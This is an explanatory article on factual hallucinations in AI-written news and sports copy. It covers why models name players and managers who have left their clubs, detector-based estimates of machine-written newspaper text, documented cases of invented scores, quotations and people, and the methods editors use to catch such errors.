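# Factual hallucination in AI-written journalism: wrong squads, invented details and how newsrooms catch them

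## How AI enters news copy and what counts as a hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a statement by a model that reads as fact but is false or unsupported by its sources. Hallucinations in journalism have included made-up quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. In sports stories, they also include placing a player at a club she left the previous summer. Software wrote routine sports and weather items before chatbots existed, but it mostly inserted data into templates. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone who supplies copy to a newspaper has had a tool that can write fluently on any subject, even without facts to support what it writes.

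### How a language model writes

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the developer runs the program over existing text and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that it gives more probability to the word that actually followed. (The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words.) To write, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product:

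P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given what stands before".

Suppose a language model has to continue the half-sentence "Eastmere's first-choice goalkeeper is", where Eastmere Town is an imaginary football club. If hundreds of old match reports in its training text put Petra Lind in goal, the model might give her name a probability of 0.7, with the rest spread over other names. If the training text stops in May and Lind moves to another club in July, the probability is still 0.7, because the model doesn't check a register of players when calculating it. Later stages of training teach a model to answer questions and follow instructions, but it still produces the answers token by token.

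A model's memory, meaning what it can state from training without looking anything up, is very uneven. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, and of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. Recalling a squad is a different task from recognising a prose style, but the pattern probably carries over, since a famous club's squad appears in far more training text than a third-division club's.

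Models also have a stated knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data end. The effective cutoff, the date that a model's memory of a particular subject actually matches, is often earlier. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or documents and gives them to the model before it writes. The fetched text becomes part of "what stands before" in the formula above, so a page naming Eastmere's new goalkeeper raises the probability of her name but does not delete the old association with Lind.

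### The routes into copy

Templates are the oldest way AI enters news copy. A programmer writes sentences with gaps, and software fills the gaps from game data, the structured record of line-ups, scores, scorers and times. According to Review of Journalism's *I, Reporter*, Canada's national news agency developed a "Hockey Bot" to cover junior hockey so that its sports journalists had time for more substantial stories.

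Newsrooms also use language models to summarise their own reporting or translate it for other readers. A researcher quoted by Toronto Metropolitan University saw a lot of potential in both uses for local papers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) describes a more doubtful practice, in which a reporter appears to have republished older, human-written stories in updated, AI-assisted form, including one from 2021. Reworked stories start from real reporting, but details such as which team a player belongs to may be out of date.

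A reporter can also use a chatbot for research and write the story without it. The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, as telling "turncoats" to resign their seats. More than two weeks later, the paper added a correction saying the words came from an AI-generated summary of his views, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. A single AI-generated sentence in an otherwise human-written article is hard to spot by its style.

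Editors see even less of how outside contributors work. The Tyee (2026) described how Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of the Local, followed up a suspicious pitch and exposed a freelancer who had already published in the Cut, the Guardian and Architectural Digest. The Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-generated column by a fake author and, according to Press Gazette's *AI in journalism*, suspected nothing until an invoice arrived under a different name. Suppliers can put AI errors in several papers at once. Researchers at Toronto Metropolitan University pointed to an AI-generated summer reading list with fake titles that several dailies printed in a syndicated section.

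Publicists also supply newsrooms with AI-generated text. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-written text, measured the press releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor. In June 2026, 48% contained AI-generated text, roughly double the rate a year earlier, according to *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026). Such text can end up in a story that a journalist otherwise writes without AI. Russell and colleagues cite a Calexico Chronicle article that the detector classed as human-written, although it contained an AI-generated quotation that someone had probably sent to the reporter.

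Some news sites have hardly any people. In October 2026, The Canadian Press described one, We News, in *Byline or bot?*. Its "journalists" are AI personas that rework other outlets' stories for more than 100 Canadian cities. The detection company Originality.ai analysed just over 200 articles under the byline of the site's Quebec correspondent, "Geneviève Tremblay", and classed them as AI-generated. Originality.ai's chief executive said they were rewritten from stories by the CBC, CTV, the Montreal Gazette and others, and The Canadian Press found its own reporting among the sources. When the agency tried to question the staff by chat, it got error messages. We News labels the profiles as AI-generated, but they carry photographs of what look like real people. Ahmed Al-Rawi, who studies news and social media at Simon Fraser University, told Nunatsiaq News in *'The theft is blatant'* that readers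 have to go through the fine print to learn that the journalists aren't real.

### How much newspaper copy is machine-written

The best available estimate is that about 9% of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 were at least partly AI-generated. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, and ran each through Pangram's detector. It classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others did not.

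The share varied widely around this average. It was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000, 9.3% at smaller ones, and 37.8% in the sports coverage of one chain, CherryRoad Media. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, which fits the point about outside copy. Authors rarely disclosed using AI; the researchers found only seven who did in 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper.

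All of these numbers come from a detector, and some of the study's authors work for its maker, Pangram Labs. Still, false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. Among 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody had ChatGPT, the detector flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 190 articles in the main sample, where it flagged 17,059. Desai and colleagues, again with a co-author from the company, ran a newer version on 9,687 human-written English documents, and it flagged none. The evidence is weaker for articles labelled as AI. In a test set, a rival detector, GPTZero, matched 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels, perhaps because the two products treat mixed text differently. Reducing the headline figure accordingly would still leave about 7%.

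The detector behind this figure looks for machine-written prose, so it will generally miss a reporter who takes a wrong name from a chatbot and types the sentence personally. The figure also dates from summer 2025, more than a year ago. The project's website, AI News Audit, has since added articles up to June 2026 and moved to a newer detector, but it did not give a new overall share with that update. I would guess that the share is higher today, given what happened to press releases over the same period, but I have no measurement to confirm it.

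Results from elsewhere depend on what the researchers counted. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that a model rewrote or revised about 2.5% of items on average at three Turkish news outlets since 2023, a share so low that it is hard to distinguish from classifier error. Two other estimates cover the wider web rather than newspapers. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported for the Pew Research Center that one in ten of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing. Among newly published articles and listicles, the share has been around half since early 2025, according to a Graphite analysis that Axios covered in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

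### Three kinds of error

Researchers use several sets of terms for hallucination, and these do not quite match. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish factuality (whether a statement agrees with the world) from faithfulness (whether it agrees with the input). They also use "extrinsic" for anything a model adds that its source does not contain, even if the addition is true. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses the same word for output inconsistent with the training data or with reality. For an editor, it is more useful to sort errors by the check that would catch them.

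A stale fact was once true but is presented as true now. "Petra Lind starts in goal for Eastmere on Saturday" was a reasonable sentence in April but became stale when she moved in July. Many genuine articles support it, so a quick search may seem to confirm it, and only a source with a date can show whether it is still true.

An invented fact was never true. For example, "Eastmere's captain, Ines Okoro, signed a new three-year contract on Friday" is invented if there was no such contract or Okoro doesn't exist. A search for an invented fact should find nothing, but finding nothing doesn't prove that a claim was invented, because small clubs do many things that nobody reports.

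A statement can also depart from a source that the model was given. Suppose an editor supplies Saturday's team sheet, which lists the defender Marta Solberg among the substitutes, and the model writes, "Solberg started at left-back." Anyone who compares the sentence with the sheet will see the mistake. CTV News found a possible real case on the site lcn.today, which ran a story remarkably like CTV's own about a two-year-old who needed a kidney donor. It had the same photograph but a different headline and different names and places. It is unknown whether a model garbled the details or somebody changed them on purpose.

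These categories overlap. If the team sheet names a new goalkeeper and the model still writes "Lind", the sentence is stale and also contradicts its source. A model can also copy an old squad page perfectly and still be wrong because the page is out of date. Checking a story against its source documents therefore does not replace checking whether it is true.

Russell and colleagues defined hallucination as fluent text that is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to its source, which covers all of this. They reviewed 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. The models may not explain the whole difference, because flagged articles are more common at small papers, which may also have fewer people to check any kind of copy.

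There is a formal definition too, which Cossio takes from a theoretical paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let f(s) be the one correct output for an input s, and let h[i] be a model after stage i of its training. The model hallucinates if

∀i ∃s : h[i](s) ≠ f(s)

that is, if at every stage some input remains that it gets wrong. The proof that every computable model does so works by diagonalisation: one constructs an f that disagrees with each stage of the model on at least one input. A sports desk should not read too much into this. The theorem guarantees that some such f exists, and it does not show that the membership of a football squad is one. The definition also counts "I do not know" as a failure wherever f(s) is a name. In a newspaper, abstention, where a model leaves a detail out or states that it does not know, is often the right outcome.

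### Why squads make a good test

A squad ("roster" in North America) is the set of players registered with a team on a given date. In most professional football leagues, clubs can register new players only during set transfer windows, typically a long one between seasons and a short one mid-season. There are exceptions, such as players without a club, but most changes happen in known weeks. Anyone who knows a model's cutoff can therefore work out which windows its training data doesn't cover. Changes of manager are harder to place this way because a club can dismiss a manager on any day of the year.

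Each name in a squad is also right or wrong on a given date. A player on loan may belong to one club and play for another, but registration decides which squad she is in. The league or tournament organiser keeps an official list, because it has to know who is eligible to play. Most claims in a news story are harder to settle, and some, such as whether a striker is "out of form" or what a manager said in a corridor, have no official record to check.

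Checking names against last season's squad list as well as today's can distinguish outdated facts from invented ones. A name that appears only on last season's list suggests an outdated fact, while one on neither list suggests an invention, once the checker has ruled out misspellings and players from earlier seasons.

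## The factual errors found in AI-written sports and news stories

On May 31, 2026, Manchester City beat Brighton 4-0 at Wembley in the final of the Women's FA Cup, the main knockout competition in English women's football. She Kicks, the website of Britain's oldest women's football magazine, reported the score as 2-0. The site soon took the report down, but the trade publication Press Gazette had kept a screenshot. *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites* (Waugh, 2026) lists the report's errors, which outnumber those in most public cases involving a single story.

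Clickout Media, a digital marketing company, had bought the sites She Kicks, Football Blog and Sportscasting a few months earlier. All three had employed human journalists. Clickout earns a fee or a share of revenue for sending gamblers to online casinos, and a site with a good reputation at Google helps its casino pages rank higher in searches. The match reports presumably only have to keep the site looking like a sports site, so a wrong score does the company little harm.

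The evidence that AI wrote the articles is strong but partly indirect. Waugh describes new "reporters" on the three sites who publish several articles a day and have hardly any presence elsewhere online. Identifai, a service that checks images, classed the byline picture of one writer on each site as AI-generated. Pangram's text detector rated one Sportscasting article and one Football Blog article as 100% AI-generated, but Waugh gives no score for the cup-final report.

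### Sorting the errors in the cup-final report

ESPN's match data page, *Brighton v Man City* (2026), lists the scorers as Khadija Shaw (38 minutes), Alex Greenwood (first-half stoppage time), Aoba Fujino (66) and Vivianne Miedema (87). The table compares Waugh's findings with this record.

| In the She Kicks report | In fact | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The score was 2-0 | It was 4-0 | Invented, although 2-0 was the half-time score |
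| Wrong scorers and wrong descriptions of the goals | Shaw, Greenwood, Fujino and Miedema scored | Invented |
| Players who had already left took part | They were no longer at the club | Stale about the club, invented about the match |
| Other players who were not in the teams took part | They did not play | Undetermined |
| Gareth Taylor was Manchester City's manager | He left in 2025 and now manages Liverpool | Stale |
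| Quotations from Taylor | They appear nowhere else online except in a reprint | Probably invented |

The 2-0 score seems unlikely to have come from an unfinished match. The score did stay at 2-0 from the end of the first half until Fujino's goal, but a half-time report would have named Shaw and Greenwood as the scorers, and She Kicks got the scorers wrong too.

Errors about players who have left a club are harder to classify because each one involves two claims. Suppose a story describes the imaginary goalkeeper Petra Lind making a fine save for Eastmere, months after her transfer. The claim that she plays for Eastmere is out of date, and the save is invented, since she wasn't on the pitch. An editor who notices only the transfer might swap in the new goalkeeper's name. The story would then credit a current Eastmere player with a save that never happened, which would be harder to catch than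 the original mistake.

Waugh doesn't name the players who were in neither team, so outsiders can't tell whether they were injured, played for a third club or didn't exist. With the names, a checker would start with the line-up, because a squad list also includes players who didn't play, such as an injured defender. The checker would then look at the current and older squad lists.

Taylor's quotations appeared on She Kicks and on OneFootball, a football news platform that had reprinted the story. Someone who searched for the words could mistake the reprint for independent confirmation. Finding the quotations nowhere else is also stronger evidence against them than it would be for a small club. The final drew 43,917 people, and other outlets would normally carry the winning manager's comments, though Taylor was not in fact the winning manager.

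None of this shows how the errors arose. Waugh worked from the published text and did not examine Clickout's software, and the company did not reply to questions. A model relying only on its training data could easily produce an outdated manager and squad, and so could software that fetched old web pages. The software may also have rewritten a report on an earlier match between the two clubs. That might explain the manager, the departed players and even the score, but it wouldn't explain quotations that no other site carries. The software probably either had no accurate report of the final or ignored the one it had, since any such report would have given the score near the top.

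### Other stories from the same publisher

Another She Kicks story named Matt Beard as manager of Liverpool's women's team, though he had left the club in 2025 and died that September.

The errors about Beard and Taylor could have a single cause. Taylor now holds the post that She Kicks attributed to Beard, and a writer who knew this would have avoided both mistakes. Both men left their clubs in 2025, so information about the league from before their departures would produce both errors. A model whose effective cutoff falls before the departures would be likely to make them, but relying on old web pages would have the same effect.

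Sportscasting published a story based on an interview that the England footballer Declan Rice gave to British Vogue, and quoted him on the mood in the team: "There are no cliques, it's just one big group". Waugh found that the quotations were not in the Vogue article, by Olivia Marks, or anywhere else online. The error is easy to expose, because the story identifies its source and anyone can read the interview. It is much harder to suspect, because footballers say this sort of thing about most teams they play in and nobody would complain about it.

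Football Blog ran an article about a warning from Tottenham's manager, Roberto De Zerbi, with an AI-generated image of him that looked nothing like the real press conference. Waugh reports no factual mistake in the text. But a news picture can also be factually wrong, for example about where someone sat or what was behind him, and footage of the event can reveal such errors.

A byline can also be out of date. Ben Touati, a writer at Esports Insider, another Clickout site, lost his job in March 2026. Months later, 28 casino articles appeared under his name on the site's German-language pages, according to a Press Gazette investigation relayed in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer's byline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Touati says he didn't write them. A language model may well have written the text, but his name more likely came from the publishing system or from a person who chose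 it.

### The main types of error

"Stale" and "invented" describe whether a statement was ever true. Sorting errors by subject also helps anyone checking a story, because the subject determines which record to open. The Clickout cases and some from other publishers fall into six types.

| Type | Typical look | Why a reader might believe it | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former player, manager or official presented as current | The right name for the job, in the wrong year | The name is familiar, and many older articles agree with it | A dated squad list, or the club's or council's current list of members |
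| Wrong result or match detail | A plausible score with names and minutes | Precise numbers suggest that somebody looked them up | The official match record; video, for how a goal was scored |
| Invented quotation | A bland remark that suits the speaker | Quotation marks suggest that a reporter heard the words | The recording, transcript or original interview |
| Invented person, organisation or work | An ordinary name with a title attached | Many real local groups leave little trace online | Membership lists, public registers or library catalogues |
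| Merged people | A real person with somebody else's job, words or career | A search confirms that the person exists | A biography that gives the person's employer and dates |
| Confused places | A local story with a few details that do not fit | The place name is the reader's own | The original story and the local authority's records |

The table covers what a story states, and a single sentence can belong in several rows. The link between the error and AI is better established in some of the cases that follow than in others.

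### Former officials and invented sources

AI-written stories about councils, like those about clubs, can include people who have since left. Tobitt, in *London news website publishes misleading 'AI-generated fiction'*, examined North London News, an apparently AI-generated site that reworks stories from real local outlets. One article, about Barnet Council's rejection of a plan for 1,485 homes, named "Sury Kathri" as chair of the planning committee. The correct spelling is Sury Khatri, and he had stopped being a councillor several years earlier. The misspelling makes the error harder to catch, because an exact search for the printed name may miss records showing that he had left.

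The short article attributed Khatri's statement to reporting by "Jane Doe" of the Barnet Times, who does not exist. It also cited a John Smith of the Finchley Press, a newspaper that has closed. A different article quoted the chair of an East Finchley residents' association, but neither she nor the association seems to exist. The fake books in the Chicago Sun-Times's summer reading list are the same type of error.

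Tobitt had more obvious clues than most AI-written copy provides. Several stories had "Inverted Pyramid Structure" as a subheading, the name for the newswriting convention of putting the most important facts first. One included a line of AI output saying that it would now craft a comprehensive news report.

David Floyd, whose company publishes several north London papers, told Tobitt that readers could be taken in because the fiction sits among key points that are broadly correct. Cracknell, who edits one of those papers, the Enfield Dispatch, adds in *How AI is polluting the internet* that such sites look slick. Both complaints come from the publisher whose stories the site copied, and neither man measured what readers believed. Their explanation is still plausible, because a resident who recognises the street and the housing plan has little reason to look up the committee chair.

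### Wrong results

Humans can also introduce errors into AI-written articles. In 2026 ESPN published a recap of the Houston Rockets' 97-86 win over the Denver Nuggets in the Summer League, an off-season basketball competition, and listed "ESPN Generative AI Services" as the author. The headline contradicted the result. Front Office Sports' *ESPN Blames Human for Headline Error in AI Article* (2026) reports that ESPN attributed the mistake to a human and said a person reviews and publishes every AI-written article. If that is right, the error came from the people responsible for preventing it. Readers who saw only the article would probably have blamed the model.

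When ESPN introduced AI recaps in 2024, a launch graphic gave the wrong date for a National Women's Soccer League match and the wrong record for one team, Front Office Sports reported. The errors appeared to be AI-generated, and ESPN replaced the graphic.

The evidence of AI use is weaker in the case of 95.7 The Game, a Californian radio station. In April 2026 it posted a clip about the San Jose Sharks' 4-3 comeback win over Anaheim in ice hockey. In the caption, the Sharks were "down by 2 goals in the fourth period". Keeley (2026) pointed out that there is no fourth period and that the Sharks had never trailed by more than one goal. The claim that AI wrote the caption comes from a presenter at a rival station, who cited unnamed people inside 95.7 The Game and was clearly enjoying himself.

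One of the caption's two errors is much easier to catch than the other. Any hockey fan would notice the fourth period. If the caption had put the Sharks two goals down in the third period, it would still have been false, but only someone who had watched the game or checked the match record would have known.

### Invented quotations

The causes of invented quotations are sometimes known because journalists have had to explain themselves to their employers. Three cases in Press Gazette's list of AI mistakes show that these quotations can arise in very different ways.

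The technology site Ars Technica fired the reporter Benj Edwards after he used a paraphrase of a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh, as direct quotations. Edwards had tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post with an AI tool. When the tool refused to process the post, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. At some point in this process, the paraphrase ended up in his notes, and he didn't compare them with the blog before quoting from them.

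Peter Vandermeersch, former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, repeatedly made a similar mistake in his blog on journalism. He used chatbots to summarise reports and then wrote his posts from the summaries. A reporter at the Dutch paper NRC, which Vandermeersch once edited, found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts.

At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, a journalist used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article. The tool never received the article, and it made up results. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist.

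The Ars Technica quotation paraphrased a real text and may have represented Shambaugh's opinions fairly. The words that the New York Times wrongly attributed to Pierre Poilievre also began as a summary of his views. An editor who asks only whether the person would say such a thing can miss this kind of error. Finding it requires comparing the quotation word for word with the original. The Berlingske quotations had no source text, so even the opinions in them had no basis. Nobody has established which of these two kinds of error occurred with Rice.

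In December 2025, Washington Post staff found invented quotes and misattributed information in the paper's AI-generated podcasts less than 48 hours after their launch, according to Futurism, which cites the news site Semafor. Such errors are harder for listeners to spot than for readers, because listeners can't see where a quotation begins and ends, and it takes more effort to search for a sentence they have only heard.

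### Merged people and confused places

There are fewer documented cases of AI-written news merging two people. The closest is again from North London News, whose planning story quoted "Councillor Rebecca Challice, vice-chair". Tobitt found that Challice is a real councillor, but in Hertsmere, a district of Hertfordshire outside London. The model may have confused her with a Barnet councillor, or it may have made up a name for the post that happened to be real. A quick search would confirm that Councillor Challice exists, so a checker also has to notice which council she sits on.

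Reporters have long confused people who share a name. In 2025 the Times of London published what it presented as an interview with Bill de Blasio, the former mayor of New York, about the mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani. According to the personal blog Notes from the UK (2025), the reporter had actually interviewed Bill DeBlasio, a wine importer from Long Island. The importer was highly critical of Mamdani, whom the former mayor supported. The quotes were genuine, so checking them against the reporter's notes would not have revealed the error.

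During the 2026 men's World Cup, the website El-Balad accidentally revealed how an automated publisher might cause such a merger. Bassyonni's *Ermedin Demirović headline unavailable under verified facts* (2026) reports Mexico's 2-0 win over South Africa in the opening match, then calls Demirović, a Bosnian forward, "the required headline name here" even though the facts do not include him in the match. Bassyonni's *Ricardo Pepi headline impossible due to missing facts* (2026), published a few hours later, says the American striker "cannot be used here" because the facts in the prompt support only a story about Alejandro Zendejas and the United States squad. On the day of the Mexico story, the same byline also appeared on stories about a Facebook outage, a rocket launch and Canadian household debt.

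Software likely gave the model a popular search term as the headline name, together with facts about somebody else. In both cases the model correctly declined to connect the two, and the site published the refusal as news. These pages look absurd, but they don't say that Demirović played. If the model had followed the instruction, it would have produced an ordinary-looking match report that included a player from a third country, and probably nobody would have commented on it.

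An AI-written story can confuse two places even when it otherwise copies its source accurately. In November 2026 London News North, one of a group of AI-generated local sites, reported that a school in Enfield was to become apartments for seniors. Enfield is a borough of north London, but Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites...*, cites Press Gazette's finding that the story seemed to come from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut newspaper, and concerned a town called Enfield in that state. If the rewrite was otherwise faithful, an editor could have checked every sentence against the original and still missed the error, unless they also checked where the original came from. The vocabulary is a small clue, since a London paper would more naturally write "flats" and "older people".

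Sports desks can also confuse teams that share a name. Chile has an Everton and Uruguay has a Liverpool, and in England the men's and women's teams of a club usually share its name. A search for "Manchester City manager" may well return the manager of the men's team when the story is about the women's. A checker therefore needs to know the competition as well as the club before opening a squad list.

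### Squad errors beyond She Kicks

Few squad errors are fully documented relative to the amount of AI-written sports content, perhaps partly because each item has a tiny audience. Beatline Sports, a podcast network that started around August 2026, releases a daily episode for every team in eight professional leagues, plus college basketball and American football, for a total of more than 300 episodes a day. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) puts its founder's monthly audience at 158,208 downloads. If all of those were for new Beatline episodes, each episode would average about 18 downloads. A listener who hears the wrong shortstop named can switch off and has little reason to report the error.

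Podnews, relaying criticism from the sports media site Awful Announcing, also reports factual errors and mispronounced names in almost every Beatline episode. It gives no count, so "almost every" isn't a measured error rate. Still, the criticism suggests that the small number of published cases is a poor guide to how often such errors occur.

Hallucinations are even harder to count on Facebook, where pages posing as team fan sites post fake AI-generated material, in some cases more than 50 times a day. Front Office Sports (2026) takes that figure from a January report by Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation. Most of the pages about American football's NFL list the addresses and phone numbers of local small businesses to appear legitimate. Some of their false stories may be hallucinations, but an operator can also ask a model to invent a sensational transfer. The posts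 look the same either way, and checking a squad list would show that the transfer was false but not whether anyone intended the falsehood.

Checking records won't reveal other faults. Defector's *There's A New Disruptor Throwing Terrible AI Slop At Sports Fans* (2026) found Beatline's lack of substance more striking than its factual mistakes. In an episode about the New York Mets baseball team's acquisition of the star pitcher Tarik Skubal, the hosts worried about whether the team's outfielders were good enough at defence to justify the deal, then noted that Skubal "gives up fewer hard contacts". A pitcher who allows less hard contact generally gives the outfielders less to do, so the argument would make no sense even if every name and statistic were right.

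## Why models name players and managers who have left

In *PAT-Questions*, Meem, Rashid and colleagues (2024) asked five language models which team Cristiano Ronaldo currently played for. He was at Al Nassr in Saudi Arabia, but all five named a club he had left. GPT-3.5 answered Manchester United, which was correct when its training data ended in January 2022. Llama 2 answered Juventus, although its training data ran until September 2022, a year after Ronaldo had moved from Juventus back to Manchester United, and almost certainly covered the move.

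GPT-3.5's answer went out of date after training, which will happen to any model that relies on memory alone. Llama 2's answer was already out of date when its training data ended, and the reason lies in how a model learns to connect a player with a club.

### How a model links a player with a club

A model learns to link Petra Lind with her club, Eastmere, from match reports, transfer rumours, fan pages and encyclopedia articles, not from a fact that someone entered. Each of these texts makes "Eastmere" slightly more probable near her name. When Lind moves, the effect of the older texts remains. Newer texts make her new club more probable too, and the two associations compete.

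The model also has few clues about which sentences are newer. "Lind made six saves for Eastmere" reads the same whether someone wrote it in 2019 or 2025. The web page probably had a date at the top, but training generally doesn't use it, according to Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. In the news articles they used, only about 3.9% of sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018. They call the result averaging, where a model that has read both that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers may have low confidence in either.

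A model can keep naming a player's old club after she leaves because a long spell there produces far more training text than a few months at the new one. Suppose a player named Lind spent eight seasons at an imaginary club, Eastmere, and the training text has 50 sentences from each season that place her there. She moves to Norhaven, also imaginary, in July, and the training text includes 40 sentences about her there before it ends in December. A model that simply reproduced these proportions would give Eastmere a probability of 400/440, or about 0.91. At 50 sentences a season, Norhaven would need eight seasons to match Eastmere's total.

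Real models use the surrounding words as well as counts, so a year in the question or the name of a Norhaven teammate can change the odds. A famous player's transfer also produces a burst of coverage, but much of it repeats the old club's name ("the former Eastmere goalkeeper Petra Lind"), and a goalkeeper in a lower division may get only a few lines. The same happens with managers, because a long or successful spell produces far more text than a successor's first weeks.

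### What TempLAMA showed about older models

Dhingra and colleagues tested for this problem with TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers change over time. They started from a November 2020 snapshot of Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and chose nine relations, including a player's team and a team's head coach. For each relation, they took the 1,000 most frequent subjects and wrote a question for every year in which an answer held. The resulting 50,310 questions cover 2010 to 2020 and include 9,033 about players' teams and 4,886 about head coaches. For example, the correct answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

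To test how much missing dates matter, researchers trained versions of Google's T5 model on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018. One version got only the text, and another got the text with its year of publication in front. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their words overlapped with the correct answer. On questions about 2010 to 2018, the version with dates scored 29.6 and the one without scored 28.1. On questions about 2019 and 2020, the scores were 22.2 and 19.8. Dates helped slightly, but both versions did poorly.

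For 2014, the model without dates put the quarterback Peyton Manning at the Indianapolis Colts, where he had made his name, when he was playing for the Denver Broncos. It also named Zinedine Zidane as Real Madrid's head coach in 2015, before he had the job. So the model can give the better-known answer even when it is too recent, although in a story about today's team the mistake will usually be an old name. The same model did worse than models trained on a single year's news when an answer had been true for less than five years, and better when it had been true for longer. This is a problem for sports desks because many players leave a club within five years.

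Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024), in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, turned TempLAMA into ordinary questions and put them to general-purpose models. Accuracy was higher for more recent facts up to a peak at 2015 or 2017, depending on the model, and then fell towards 2020. All of the models had training data from 2021 or later, so a cutoff before 2020 can't explain the decline. Alpaca, a small model derived from Meta's LLaMA, placed the quarterback Tom Brady at the New England Patriots in 2020, although he had joined Tampa Bay that year after two decades in New England.

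Wallat and colleagues call this temporal inertia. They checked how often a model failed to follow a subject's most recent change and estimated rates of 9% to 19% across three models. A cruder failure, giving the same answer whatever year the question named, was more common and affected 21% to 67% of the relations they checked. One model, RedPajama, placed Ronaldo at Real Madrid in every year.

Their explanation is that older facts are more common in the training data and that the web takes time to catch up with a change. This fits the Brady example well, but they offered it as a hypothesis. They measured the models' answers, not how often each fact occurred in the training text.

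### The effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, did look inside the training data. They introduced the term effective cutoff and estimated such dates from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If it gives every token a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2. Text that closely resembles the training data usually has low perplexity.

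The method has four steps:

1. Collect the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, each as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. Average the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Suppose Eastmere's page listed Lind in goal until July and her successor afterwards. If a model has lower perplexity on the June version than on the August version, its knowledge matches June better, even if its developer states a December cutoff. A single page is too noisy to rely on, so the method uses thousands. Cheng and colleagues found that the results became less consistent with only 50.

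For some models, the effective and stated dates agreed. Pythia and two other models trained on a collection called the Pile best matched Wikipedia's March 2020 version, the date of the copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents that the researchers identified in its training data were pre-2023 versions.

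Most of these older versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. In a crawl from 2023, the researchers found Wikipedia text dating back to 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters missed many documents that differed only slightly, in one case only in spaces and line breaks. Falcon's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data, which ran to February 2023. Copies on other sites got in anyway, and the model trained only on that data best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

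Comparing two versions of Pythia gives the most direct evidence that the number of copies matters. The standard training data contained three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. When the developers trained a version on data without those repeats, the sharp match with March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. This supports the hypothesis of Wallat and colleagues, since both versions were trained on the newest text, but one was trained on fewer copies of it.

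The effective cutoff also depends on the kind of source. For New York Times articles, which mostly stay unchanged after publication, perplexity began to rise at about the date the models' web data ended. A club's squad page is more like a Wikipedia article, because people keep rewriting it while old copies survive elsewhere. A model could therefore have been trained on match reports from this spring and still produce a squad list that fits an earlier season.

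Low perplexity shows that a model predicts a text's wording well, but the model may still answer a question differently from the text. The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to words, which chatbot users normally can't see. The models that Cheng and colleagues analysed are several generations old, so RedPajama's gap of almost four years isn't a reliable estimate for today's models.

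### Newer models and their stated cutoffs

More recent models still give outdated answers from memory. *MINED* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed 15 models a picture and asked about a fact that changes, such as "Which club does the person in the image currently play for?" The questions also covered countries, companies, universities, other organisations and competitions, and the models did worst on sport.

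When asked about the current state of affairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, gave the latest answer for 28% of the facts, an outdated one for 54% and an irrelevant one for 18%. The newest model in the test, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Vision from August 2025, gave an outdated answer for 64%. These percentages cover all six subjects, so they aren't error rates for footballers' clubs alone.

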